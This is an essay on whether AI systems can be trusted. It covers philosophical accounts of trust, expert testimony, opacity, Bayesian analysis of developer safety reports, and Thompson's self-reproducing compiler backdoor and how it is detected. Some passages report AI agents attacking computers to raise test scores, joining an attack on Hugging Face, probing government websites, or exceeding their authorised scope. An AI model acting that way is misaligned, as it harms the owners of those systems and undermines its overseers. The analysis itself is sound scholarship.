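The reductive view is compatible with the case of the careful company if reliance on the network counts as a separate matter with its own evidence. But not everything people say about trusting an AI system can be restated as a claim about its makers. Someone can say "I still trust the company, but I no longer trust its tool" without contradicting themselves, which would be impossible if trust in the tool were just trust in the company.

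Fei Song has suggested a way to include the machine. As Kelp and Simion (2024) describe her proposal in *Trustworthy AI*, we can and should trust a whole network of people and machines if the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Neither triage company would pass, since the careful one has an unreliable machine and the fraudulent one has dishonest people. That result is useful to a buyer, who needs both the people and the machine to be sound. Kelp and Simion object that the proposal would also have us trust some networks that treat a group of people unjustly, since this can happen even when every person means well and every machine is reliable, as with systemic racism.

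### Giving a machine discretion

Philip Nickel tries to keep the moral side of trust without making the machine morally responsible. On his account, A trusts B when A gives B discretion over something valuable, expecting both that B will do its job and that it ought to. Durán and Pozzi's example is a doctor who lets an AI system estimate how likely patients are to need intensive care after surgery. She literally trusts the system itself, but its designers are morally obliged to make sure it works and deserve the blame if they neglect that obligation.

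This fits both companies fairly well. The careful company met its obligation, but its tool didn't do what a triage tool should, so the director's trust in it was disappointed and she has nobody to blame. The fraudulent company failed to meet its obligation because it never ran the tests, but its tool worked anyway.

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) objects that Nickel misidentifies what is being trusted. If a phone fails and its owner feels betrayed by the engineer who designed it, she was trusting the engineer's skill or goodwill. Durán and Pozzi similarly suggest that Nickel's view may really be about trust in the designers.

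The objection works when the designers are at fault. It works less well against the careful company, whose designers did everything the director trusted them to do, so it can't be her trust in them that was disappointed. But Nickel then has to explain why her disappointment differs from that of a driver whose dependable old car finally breaks down, since a car also has a job it ought to do. If he says that the driver trusted the car too, his account covers far more than AI, and if he says that the driver only relied on it, he has to explain what a triage tool has that a car lacks. The likely answer is discretion, since the tool settles a question that a nurse would otherwise have settled, while the car only goes where the driver steers it.

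### Reliance without checking

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust in AI without appealing to moral expectations. A doctor has "simple trust" in a medical AI system when she is willing to rely on it without gathering more information about how well it works. At first she watches how it performs to judge its accuracy, and she begins to trust it when, after enough good results, she stops checking. If she also considers the system trustworthy, she has a fuller kind of trust that they call "paradigmatic trust".

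The account describes a real change. A triage nurse who stops comparing the tool's level with her own judgement saves time but gives up the chance to catch its errors. A word for this is useful, and using it doesn't require imagining that the tool cares about her.

It is less clear that this should be called "trust". Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need constant monitoring. People rely on a bus timetable for years without checking it against the buses. Monitoring doesn't always rule out trust either, since a parent may trust a new babysitter and still ring to ask how things are going. Viehoff adds that on this account Kant's neighbours would trust him as soon as they stopped checking that he was on time, whatever they thought about his commitments to them. That loses the distinction between trust and reliance that Baier's example was meant to illustrate.

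Zanotti and colleagues offer a way around the problem with Kant by treating trust between people and trust in AI systems as two notions with a shared core. An account of trust in AI then doesn't have to explain the Kant case. But they think Ferrario's account is too narrow even for machines, because it covers only performance. Their own notion is meant to include the ethically relevant choices made in designing and using a system. For example, a company that makes a triage system has to decide how many patients with sprained ankles may wait longer so that one patient with a heart attack is seen sooner.

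Ferrario's account explains little about the two companies. Once the hospital stops checking, the director has simple trust in either tool, because simple trust depends on her attitude and not on whether the tool deserves it. Her trust in the careful company's tool is misplaced, while her trust in the fraudulent company's tool turns out well by luck. We need a different account to explain why she has a grievance against the fraudulent company.

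### Obligations that come from a function

Kelp and Simion start from trustworthiness, which they define in general as a disposition to meet one's obligations. Being trustworthy at a particular task is being disposed to meet one's obligations to do that task. Ryan would say that machines have no obligations. Kelp and Simion reply that there are facts about how anything with a function should work. A heart, for example, should pump blood when it is beating normally and connected to the right vessels. Similarly, an AI system should do what it is for, and the more strongly it is disposed to do that in the way its makers intended, the more trustworthy it is.

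On this view, the careful company's network is untrustworthy at triage and the fraudulent company's network is trustworthy at it, and we can judge each network without referring to the company that made it. This view separates the machine from its makers more clearly than the other accounts do.

Kelp and Simion also reply to the argument from betrayal. They start from Hawley's point that we may rely on a colleague's habit but have no right to feel betrayed when it lapses. They think this is because no norm required the habit. On this reading, a lapse is a betrayal rather than a disappointment if a norm was in force. An AI system's function supplies norms, so perhaps AI systems can betray us after all.

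I doubt that this is enough. A heart that stops has failed to do what it should, but it hasn't let its owner down as a friend does by breaking a promise, so "should" seems to mean something weaker for the heart. Dong-yong Choi similarly objects that having a function doesn't entail having an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation holds only when the thing is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car has violated nothing. This explains when the supposed obligation applies, but not why we should call it an obligation.

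J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise a different problem, using YouTube's recommender system. Carter describes the system's function as keeping people watching. If it does this superbly but spreads conspiracy theories along the way, it still appears perfectly trustworthy on the function account. Kelp and Simion accept that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but deny that it is trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders. They say the harm is a reason to change the recommender or stop using it, but has no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

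This is consistent, and it fits the three-place form of trust, in which we always have to specify what we trust the system to do. But it lets whoever designed or chose the system decide what its function is. If a triage company secretly built its tool to keep the queue short, the tool might be very trustworthy for that purpose, but a director who read only that it was "trustworthy" would not learn whether it could identify heart attacks.

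### Machines as agents

Other writers accept that trust needs an agent and argue that AI systems are agents in a modest sense. Durán and Pozzi discuss three versions of this argument. Georg Starke and colleagues start with the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. They count the key as an agent in a minimal sense because it makes people lock the door, and they think an AI system has at least as good a claim to be one. Melvin Chen holds that AI systems have intentions derived from those of the people who made them. Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh look at how a system functions and how others perceive and reason about it. They regard the belief that only humans can have intentions as a prejudice in favour of our own species.

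The best argument for this approach is that people often handle a complicated system better by asking what it is aiming at than by asking how it works. An agent that attacks a company's computers to get a good test score is easier to understand and guard against if we think of it as pursuing the score.

Durán and Pozzi object that minimal agency may be the wrong kind of agency for trust. If a Berlin key is an agent, then being an agent doesn't make something answerable for what it does. Starke and colleagues would say that a network with discriminatory effects gives us less reason to trust its "intentions". Suppose the careful triage company's network mostly misses heart attacks in women. Calling that a bad intention, in the weak sense, adds nothing to the error figures and doesn't help the patients' families work out whom to complain to. Of the fraudulent triage company, they would say that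 the tool has good intentions and its owner has bad ones, which is true enough but adds nothing to what we already knew.

The objection is weaker for a more capable agent than for a key or a triage tool, and Ryan's argument also depends on capability. In 2020 he limited it to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. A language model that drafts letters, writes software and operates a computer doesn't fit that description well. Ryan also describes a machine's show of emotion as a pre-defined, programmed response, but nobody programs a learned model's responses one by one.

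Some recent behaviour also looks a little like respect for a commitment. For example, a few of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. Training on human writing could produce such refusals without any feeling behind them, so they aren't evidence of goodwill. But they do suggest that "AI systems only follow their programming" is no longer a good reason to deny that AI systems have goodwill. The premise that these systems aren't answerable for what they do looks safer for now, because people have no settled way to hold a model to account, whatever its abilities.

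Writers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly restated these premises. Durán and Pozzi call the differences between humans and machines that sceptics rely on "rather obvious". Everett and colleagues repeat the standard claim that AI lacks the mental states trust requires, without deciding whether it is correct. They warn that findings about how people trust AI may go out of date as systems change, but they don't apply this warning to the philosophers' premises. Citing Giacomo Zanotti's 2025 paper *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, they also argue that whether a system deserves trust matters more than whether people trust it.

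The accounts of Ferrario, Nguyen, and Kelp and Simion, by contrast, apply to a twenty-year-old satnav as much as to the newest model, so better AI gives us no new reason to accept or reject them.

### How people use the word "trust"

People talk as if AI were something they can trust. Everett and colleagues report a preprint in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as natural, but rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, and respondents trusted it more in healthcare than in human resources. People also treat machines socially in less deliberate ways, applying social rules to computers and, in one virtual-reality study, adjusting their moral judgements to match those of AI characters, as they do with a group of humans.

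What people mean by "trust" seems to vary with the system. Another preprint in the same review, which covered 20 AI systems, reports that judgements of performance predicted overall trust better than moral judgements did for some systems, such as Google Maps, while the reverse was true for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

Kelp and Simion think ordinary speech counts against Ryan's side. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's rusty one. Anyone who thinks all these people are mistaken has to explain how so many came to make that mistake.

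That is a fair demand, but Ryan can meet it. People readily see human qualities in machines, and they also use words loosely, as when they say that the sun rises. The preprint about the moon may help him. Its participants treated AI as something that can have good intentions. If they say they trust AI for that reason, they mean roughly what Ryan means by "trust", and their mistake is about AI. If they only mean that it works well, he will call it reliance. A survey can measure what people believe about AI and how they talk about it, but it can't establish whether an AI system has what trust requires or which account of trust is right.

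### Losing the word "distrust"

Viehoff suggests approaching the dispute by asking which concept of trust it would be best for us to have, rather than what trust really is. He compares concepts that cover only agents with concepts that also cover things like ropes and software, and asks how well each kind helps us distinguish trust from reliance, explain cooperation, make sense of our feelings when trust fails and account for distrust. He finds that neither kind is clearly better, provided that people know which concept they are using.

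Someone might call a chatbot trustworthy because it works well, and then half-consciously treat it as well-meaning or responsible. Ryan and Pepijn Al both fear this. Al also points out that being trusted can motivate a person to do what she is trusted to do, but can't motivate an artefact. Viehoff replies that the confusion may be less common than they suppose. He cites work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible.

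Viehoff's main reply is that if AI isn't the kind of thing anyone can trust, it isn't the kind of thing anyone can distrust either, and all we can do is decline to rely on it. He thinks people need more than this when large companies press technology on them that they don't understand and can't easily avoid. Distrust brings suspicion and anger, and he wants people to be able to use both. Saying publicly that a product deserves distrust might also push its designers to do better.

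The careful company shows why a word for this might be useful. Suppose the hospital has no other triage tool and can't get one for a month. The director keeps using it but has a nurse recheck every patient at level four. She still relies on the tool, but Viehoff would say that she distrusts it while trusting the company. "She relies on it but has it checked" is longer and means much the same thing, though it leaves out her suspicion.

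The part about anger faces the same objection that Viehoff himself raised against Nickel. If the purpose of distrusting a product is to put pressure on its designers, then the designers seem to be the ones we distrust. Ryan can accept this without changing his view, since he thinks that organisations can be trusted and distrusted. Anger at the product might even help a company by drawing attention away from the people who sold it. Viehoff accepts that whether such anger does more good than harm is partly an empirical question, and that its effects are hard to predict.

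His argument is more convincing for suspicion than for anger. The director has good reason to be suspicious of the careful company's network, but no reason to be angry with the company's staff. The fraudulent company does deserve her anger, and once she discovers the fraud, she should believe nothing it tells her about the tool. But if an independent laboratory tests the network and finds it accurate, she may reasonably go on using it.

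## What trusting the developers can and cannot support

A medical director considering a triage tool has to rely on the company that made it for most of what she believes about it. She did not run the tests, and she would need training in statistics and machine learning to judge whether the company ran them well. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that almost everyone is in this position about almost everything. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, though he didn't have the evidence for either. After his struggles with first-year calculus, he doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

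Hardwig thinks such beliefs can still be reasonable. Suppose A is an expert on a drug and B is not. B has good reason to believe what A says about the drug if B has good reason to think that A has done the necessary long, systematic inquiry. B's reason is about A, not the drug, and B may be unable to follow A's reasoning even when A explains it. B may also have heard about A through a chain of other people, but Hardwig insists that the chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a thousand people believe that a triage tool is safe only because they heard it from one another, none of them has a good reason to believe it.

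Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years just collecting the data. Whoever signs the safety report on a large AI model probably also relies on colleagues who ran the tests, and they rely on others who trained the model and wrote the software.

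B can check on A by asking other experts, but Hardwig points out that this only extends her dependence to them. She could also study the subject and decide for herself, though he thinks she would usually do worse than by deferring even to a mediocre expert. He allows that B can reasonably refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the answer, who lie, or who cover for their colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can detect a colleague's bias by testing his arguments.

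*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardwig's idea to AI agents, which may get their information from other agents. If a nurse asks an agent whether two drugs are safe together, the answer may reach her through several learned models, and she may have no way to find out whether it originally came from anyone who has the evidence.

### Choosing which experts to believe

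Hardwig calls a layperson's trust in an expert blind, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks this overlooks how much a layperson can learn about the speaker. If a passer-by states a difficult mathematical proposition, it matters whether he is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Someone in a parked car with her eyes closed may believe a man calling out the colours of passing cars, until she opens her eyes and sees that he is blindfolded.

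Goldman asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree. Suppose the triage company claims its network recognises heart attacks as well as a doctor does, and a university cardiologist claims it misses many of them in women. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help the director: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, third parties' assessments of the two experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

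The director will find the arguments hard to use. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check now or later. For the director, "The network is well calibrated on held-out data" is esoteric, but "We tested it at four hospitals" is exoteric because she can telephone the hospitals. Goldman also thinks that if the cardiologist answers every point the company makes and the company never answers his, she has some reason to believe he knows more, although she can't assess the answers themselves. Quick and fluent replies are much weaker evidence, because people can rehearse them and a company with a communications department will usually sound better prepared than a lone academic.

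Agreement among experts can also mislead. Recommendations from three other hospitals would help if each had tested the tool, but if all three had only read the company's brochure, their agreement would add no evidence beyond what the brochure says. Goldman compares such cases to a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

Experts' interests are easier to see, but in AI they are mostly the same. The people who know most about a commercial model generally work for the company that sells it, so a layperson will struggle to find an expert who is both well informed and disinterested. Even Marchal and colleagues, who propose standards for trustworthy AI agents, work for Google, which sells such agents. This isn't a reason to think their proposals are wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else's opinion of them too.

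The company's earlier claims may be the most useful evidence, because outsiders can now check some that they couldn't check when the company made them. If the company predicted last year that its tool would disagree with doctors on 4% of visits, a hospital that bought the tool can now check whether it did.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, and argues that trying to settle such disputes won't reliably move a novice from doubt to a better justified judgement. That may be true of the dispute about heart attacks, but Goldman's list still seems useful for the simpler task of deciding how much to believe a company that nobody has contradicted yet.

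### From the developers to the model

Suppose that the company does well on Goldman's list. The director may then feel that she has reason to trust the model too. Spelled out, her reasoning might be:

1. The developers mean well by the people their model will affect.
2. They are competent.
3. They know what they have made.
4. So the model will do as they intend.

We reason like this about bridges, and it usually works. The reasoning requires only that trust in the makers is good evidence about the model, which is a weaker claim than the reductive view that trust in a model simply is trust in its makers.

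The claim about good intentions is doubtful for many companies. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), warns that people will treat chatbots as friends when they are services that companies control for profit. A chatbot working exactly as its developers intend might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid a commission rather than because it suits the traveller, and a friendly conversation makes the difference harder to notice. Goldhaber, in *The Levels of Trust*, adds that intentions can change after people have come to depend on a system. In his example, an assistant gives good advice about a trip to Paris, then urges the traveller to go to Des Moines, where its maker is based. Governments might also press a company to censor an assistant that many people consult about how to vote. A good record of past answers offers little protection against such changes,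 because the people who control the system can make them at any time.

A small medical company that wants its tool to catch heart attacks has interests closer to those of its patients, so the argument depends mainly on whether its developers know what they have made.

### Can anyone answer for an opaque system?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that nobody has the necessary knowledge of many AI systems. She writes about science, where researchers combine work that no single person could check. On what she calls the necessary trust view, which she finds convincing, this requires researchers to trust each other in a demanding sense, expecting honesty and care from colleagues who can take responsibility for what they do. On this view, a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope may still rely on it as long as somebody trustworthy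 understands it and takes responsibility for it.

Koskinen then borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if it is impossible, given her nature, for her to know everything about it that bears on the result. Study removes ordinary opacity but not essential opacity. Koskinen argues that many learned models are essentially opaque even to their developers, so a scientist who uses one has nobody to trust in the way the biologist trusts the makers of her microscope.

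One of her illustrations is a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. To a person it looks like a psychedelic jumble of colours. When Brown's team photographed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. The example shows that researchers can know that a network fails in a certain way without fully knowing why. They learned of this failure only because someone went looking for it.

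Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think that scientists may rely on an opaque process if validation, past use and expert knowledge show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen accepts this as a good description of what scientists do, but she objects that it covers only reliance on the machine and doesn't identify anyone who can answer for it. A classifier's output may also reflect value judgments, such as how to weigh longer waits against missed heart attacks, and she thinks someone should be able to vouch for them.

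Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen demands too much. He says that much AI-based science uses models simple enough for scientists to understand, and that these often predict as well as complicated ones. His main objection is to her notion of taking responsibility, which seems to require that a person fully understand how a system works inside. He proposes a weaker condition, that the person can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

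Peters supports the weaker condition with the example of a three-year-old boy. His parents don't fully understand his behavior, and Peters notes that his brain is more complex than any existing AI. Yet they are commonly liable if he damages somebody's property. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so under Koskinen's condition no scientist could answer even for her own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let developers escape responsibility by calling their network a mystery.

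In a response that Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Koskinen distinguishes moral and legal responsibility from "informed epistemic responsibility". She agrees that developers can be to blame for releasing a tool they cannot vouch for. But a scientist who classifies data should be able to explain the criteria for each classification if asked, and she thinks a scientist who leaves the job to an opaque model can't.

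Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques that convinced her, describe her training and report how accurate she has been. We accept this, although no one, including her, can be sure that nothing else influenced her. Software can in principle supply similar explanations for an opaque model, and developers can test them, for example by masking the part of an image that supposedly mattered and checking whether the model performs worse. Peters admits that no single method is foolproof. He suggests that responsibility and trust come in degrees, so research with an opaque model may deserve trust, but perhaps less than research that people do alone. *Of opaque oracles* also rejects Koskinen's conclusion and offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample.

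Peters seems right that developers can be answerable for a model they don't fully understand. But his example of the child also shows how little this helps the director. A neighbour who knows that the parents will pay for a broken window still doesn't know whether the boy will break one. Peters's weaker condition does require the developers to make the system reliable, but the director has to look at their tests to find out whether they have.

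Her purpose doesn't require the developers to understand the network fully, either. Hardwig's chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and a developer can have good evidence that a network finds heart attacks without knowing how it finds them. So "they know what they have made" could become "they have tested what they made, on cases like those it will meet". This supports only a narrower conclusion, that the model will probably do about as well as its developers honestly report, on cases like the ones they tested. It may still not do what they intend, because developers can know exactly what is wrong with a model and be unable to fix it.

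### How much a safety report is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the developers' honesty. Suppose that, before she reads the company's report, the director puts the probability that a model is safe at 0.9. A candid developer tests its models and reports "safe" for 95% of the safe ones and, because tests are imperfect, for 20% of the unsafe ones. (All these figures are invented.) Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the model is safe once she has read a report of "safe":

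$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.9}{0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.855}{0.875} \approx 0.98$$

Among 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and 100 are not. Candid developers report 855 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones as safe, so about 2% of the models reported as safe are unsafe, compared with 10% of all the models.

Now suppose the developer always reports "safe". The director would get the same report whether or not the model was safe, so the probability stays at 0.9. The developer may be telling the truth, as the fraudulent triage company was by luck, but the director learns nothing about the model's safety from the report.

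Usually she won't know which kind of developer she is dealing with. If 80% of developers are candid and the rest always report "safe", then a safe model gets a good report with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96, and an unsafe one with probability 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. The result is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.96 \times 0.9}{0.96 \times 0.9 + 0.36 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.864}{0.900} = 0.96$$

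The share of unsafe models among those with a good report has risen from 2.3% to 4%, even though the drop from 0.98 to 0.96 looks small. More than half of these unsafe models come from the minority of developers who always report "safe".

This assumes that candid and uncandid developers build equally safe models, which is generous to the uncandid ones. If the uncandid 20% of developers built half of the 100 unsafe models, the probability would fall to about 0.93.

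Hardwig holds that a layperson who accepts a claim on an expert's word has evidence that the expert knows the subject, but no evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against this, and probability supports the objection. A candid report from the developers makes it more likely that the model is safe, and we normally count something as evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more likely.

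But an honest report can be as uninformative as a dishonest one if the developer has no way of telling safe models from unsafe ones. If its tests pass 95% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones, an honest report that a model passed also leaves the probability at 0.9.

Even evidence that seems independent of the company's word depends on its candour. An engineer who inspects the code needs to know that the company runs the version it showed her. Researchers who study a network's inner workings need access to the right weights. A record of few accidents is reassuring only if the company reports its accidents.

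Test results are particularly easy to publish selectively. Suppose that a bad model has a 30% chance of passing any one test. A company that runs five independent tests and publishes only a pass has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to publish, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. The published result would be true, but a director who believed that the company had run only one test would think much better of the model than she should.

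### What companies have done

The director can't observe candour directly, but she can look at what AI companies have done, and their record is mixed.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and against company policy. It promised to publish the prompts and to stop employees changing them without review. On this account, one person with access could change what a widely used chatbot told the public, regardless of what the company intended. Trusting a company therefore partly means trusting its internal controls. xAI's explanation and promises count in its favour, although it offered them after users had noticed the problem, and outsiders had to take the explanation on trust.

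Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards for more capable models, in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anyone who was counting on the pledge can no longer do so, and the change suggests that competition can weaken other voluntary commitments too. But Anthropic changed the policy openly, whereas a company that wanted only to look good could have kept the pledge and ignored it when the time came. The director might reasonably trust Anthropic's promises less but still trust its test reports as much as before.

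OpenAI disclosed in late September 2026 that its agents had probed US government websites. The Associated Press reported that the probing happened over the summer, and that OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure. The pause suggests that the company took the matter seriously, but the delay before the disclosure is harder to interpret. Investigators may need weeks to work out what a large number of agents did, and a hasty account can be wrong. But until the company discloses an incident, other website owners don't know to check their own systems, and customers judge its models on an incomplete record. A buyer could reasonably ask a developer to commit in advance to a deadline for reporting incidents. The buyer could then check whether the developer met the deadline, without guessing at its motives.

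A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In the simple arithmetic, a developer who always reports "safe" would never do this, so the decision is good evidence of candour, though a real company might admit to one fault to gain trust while hiding another. The decision is also evidence that the model was unsafe. Anyone who inferred from OpenAI's responsible behaviour that its new model was safe would have contradicted OpenAI's own testers.

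### Who checks the checkers?

Outside checks can help when a developer's candour is in doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could abandon either arrangement, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

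Schneier thinks only governments can make AI companies trustworthy, through laws that penalise the people and companies behind an AI system when it does harm. He also wants companies that handle people's data to owe those people the kind of legal duty that a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client. Goldhaber puts more weight on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. Developers would write them and public institutions would verify them.

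An outside evaluator can add a great deal of evidence if her errors are independent of the developer's. Suppose a candid developer and an evaluator each report "safe" for 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If the probability that a model is safe starts at 0.9, the developer's report of "safe" raises it to about 0.98, and the same report from the evaluator raises it to about 0.995. If the evaluator merely repeats what the developer told her, her report adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 0.98. If the developer reports "safe" for every model, only the independent evaluator's report is evidence, and it raises the probability from 0.9 to about 0.98.

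An evaluator's independence depends on who pays her, what she may examine and whether she can publish without permission. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident without payment, but OpenAI limited what METR's team could examine and publish. An evaluator who works inside a company may see much more than METR did, but she also works alongside the people she is judging and may come to share their assumptions. Evaluators can still make the same mistakes as the developers even when they have a different employer.

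People who rely on an evaluation also have to trust the evaluator. The sociologist Susan Shapiro argued in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) that the people who guard against abuses of trust must themselves be trusted, so each new guardian creates new opportunities for abuse. Koskinen makes the same point about science, where researchers have to trust the reviewers who police their work. Auditors are still worth using, but an auditor's approval can't replace evidence about the auditor, and Goldman's questions about interests and past performance apply to her too.

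Peters, who wants independent bodies to audit opaque systems, conceded in 2024 that such bodies might not yet be as powerful as the institutions that keep scientists in check. Those institutions work partly because many people can examine the same evidence. Hardwig's confidence that experts will detect a biased colleague depends on their being able to test his arguments. An auditor allows this kind of testing if she publishes her methods and gives rival researchers access to the model. If she publishes only a verdict, the director has to take her word too.

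## What it takes to trust code

An engineer who can read a company's code doesn't have to take the company's word for what the code does. Suppose the triage company lets an engineer from the hospital inspect its software. Nurses may enter a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the number is above 45, the code subtracts 32 and multiplies by five ninths. Otherwise it leaves the number alone. The engineer can work out what the code will do to any number before a nurse enters it. An entry of 98.6 becomes 37, and an entry of 38.5 stays as it is.

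She can also run the instruction and look at the results. A thermometer that shows one decimal place gives only a few hundred plausible readings, so she could try them all. This becomes impractical when a program handles several inputs. Six inputs with 200 possible values each give 200⁶, or 64 trillion, combinations, and a computer that tried a million every second would need about two years. Testers therefore try a sample, and may miss a fault that occurs only in a combination they left out.

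A proof can cover every combination at once. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Here the specification might be that for every permitted entry, the result is the same temperature in Celsius. Suppose the permitted entries run from 20 to 45 in Celsius and from 68 to 113 in Fahrenheit. Any permitted number up to 45 is already in Celsius, and the instruction leaves it unchanged. Any permitted number above 45 is in Fahrenheit, and the instruction applies the right formula. These two cases cover every permitted number, so the instruction meets its specification.

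But the engineer has been reading source code, the text that programmers write, and a computer doesn't run that text directly. A program called a compiler usually translates it into a binary, a file of processor instructions that people find very hard to read. If the compiler mistranslates the source, she has learned little about the program the hospital runs by reading the source carefully.

### Thompson's compiler

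Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this worry famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The lecture shows in three stages how a compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs and leave no trace in anyone's source code.

Ken Thompson starts with a program that prints its own text. The program stores most of its text as data and prints that data twice, once as a list of stored characters and once as ordinary text. Together, the two printouts make up the whole program. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material, and it will reproduce that too.

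Next, he shows that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source code. Programmers usually write a compiler for the language C in C itself, so an existing compiler translates each new version. Suppose they want the compiler to accept "\v" as a name for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They can't yet use "\v" in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler doesn't recognise it. So they write the number 11, compile, and install the result. Then they replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler gets the number from the compiler that translated its source.

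In the last stage, Thompson adds two tricks to the compiler. When it recognises the source of the Unix login program, it inserts an instruction to accept a second password, which Thompson knows. When it recognises its own source, it inserts both tricks into the new compiler, using the self-printing technique. He compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes the tricks from the source. Anyone can then read the source of both programs line by line and find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler will keep adding the second password to every new login program and both tricks to every new compiler.

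Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code in 2023 and ran it on a simulated Unix machine. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), Cox was surprised that the code was only 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. In the 1970s, Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the corrupted compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, and they eventually broke the code's ability to copy itself, but according to Thompson they never found out what the trick was. A bug in Thompson's code caused the growth, and a careful attacker wouldn't leave such a clue.

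Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, however closely you study the source. Taken literally, this would rule out trusting almost any computer, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler, let alone the instructions built into the processor, where he thought the same attack could be hidden. He suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. If he was right, examining the code can't fully establish that it is trustworthy, and the engineer also needs evidence about the developers.

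### Compiling the compiler twice

*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to detect a compiler like Thompson's. Henry Spencer had the original idea, and Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation.

Suppose the hospital's engineer is suspicious of a compiler binary, A. Its suppliers give her some source code, *s*, and say that they made A by compiling *s* with an earlier build of the same source. She finds a second compiler, T, from unrelated suppliers. She uses T to compile *s*, which gives her a new compiler, X. Then she uses X to compile *s* again, which gives her Y, and she compares Y with A. If compile(*s*, T) stands for the result of compiling *s* with T, the steps are:

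$$X = \text{compile}(s, T), \qquad Y = \text{compile}(s, X), \qquad Y \overset{?}{=} A$$

X will look quite different from A, because two compilers rarely choose the same processor instructions for the same source. But X and the build that the suppliers used are both translations of *s*, so if everything is in order, they should produce the same output from the same input. The suppliers' build produced A from *s*, and X produced Y from *s*, so A and Y should match bit for bit.

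If A contains Thompson's tricks and T doesn't, neither X nor Y will contain them, and the comparison will fail. In Cox's run the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the corrupted one 12,918, so the engineer would have seen the difference from the sizes alone.

A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. The compiler might have stamped the time into its output, or the suppliers might have used a setting they forgot to record. A match is better evidence, but it's evidence only that A corresponds to *s*. Somebody still has to read *s* to see whether it does anything harmful. Wheeler's example is a 2016 discovery that a Microsoft compiler was quietly inserting calls to a data-collection service into the programs it compiled. His test wouldn't normally detect that kind of behaviour.

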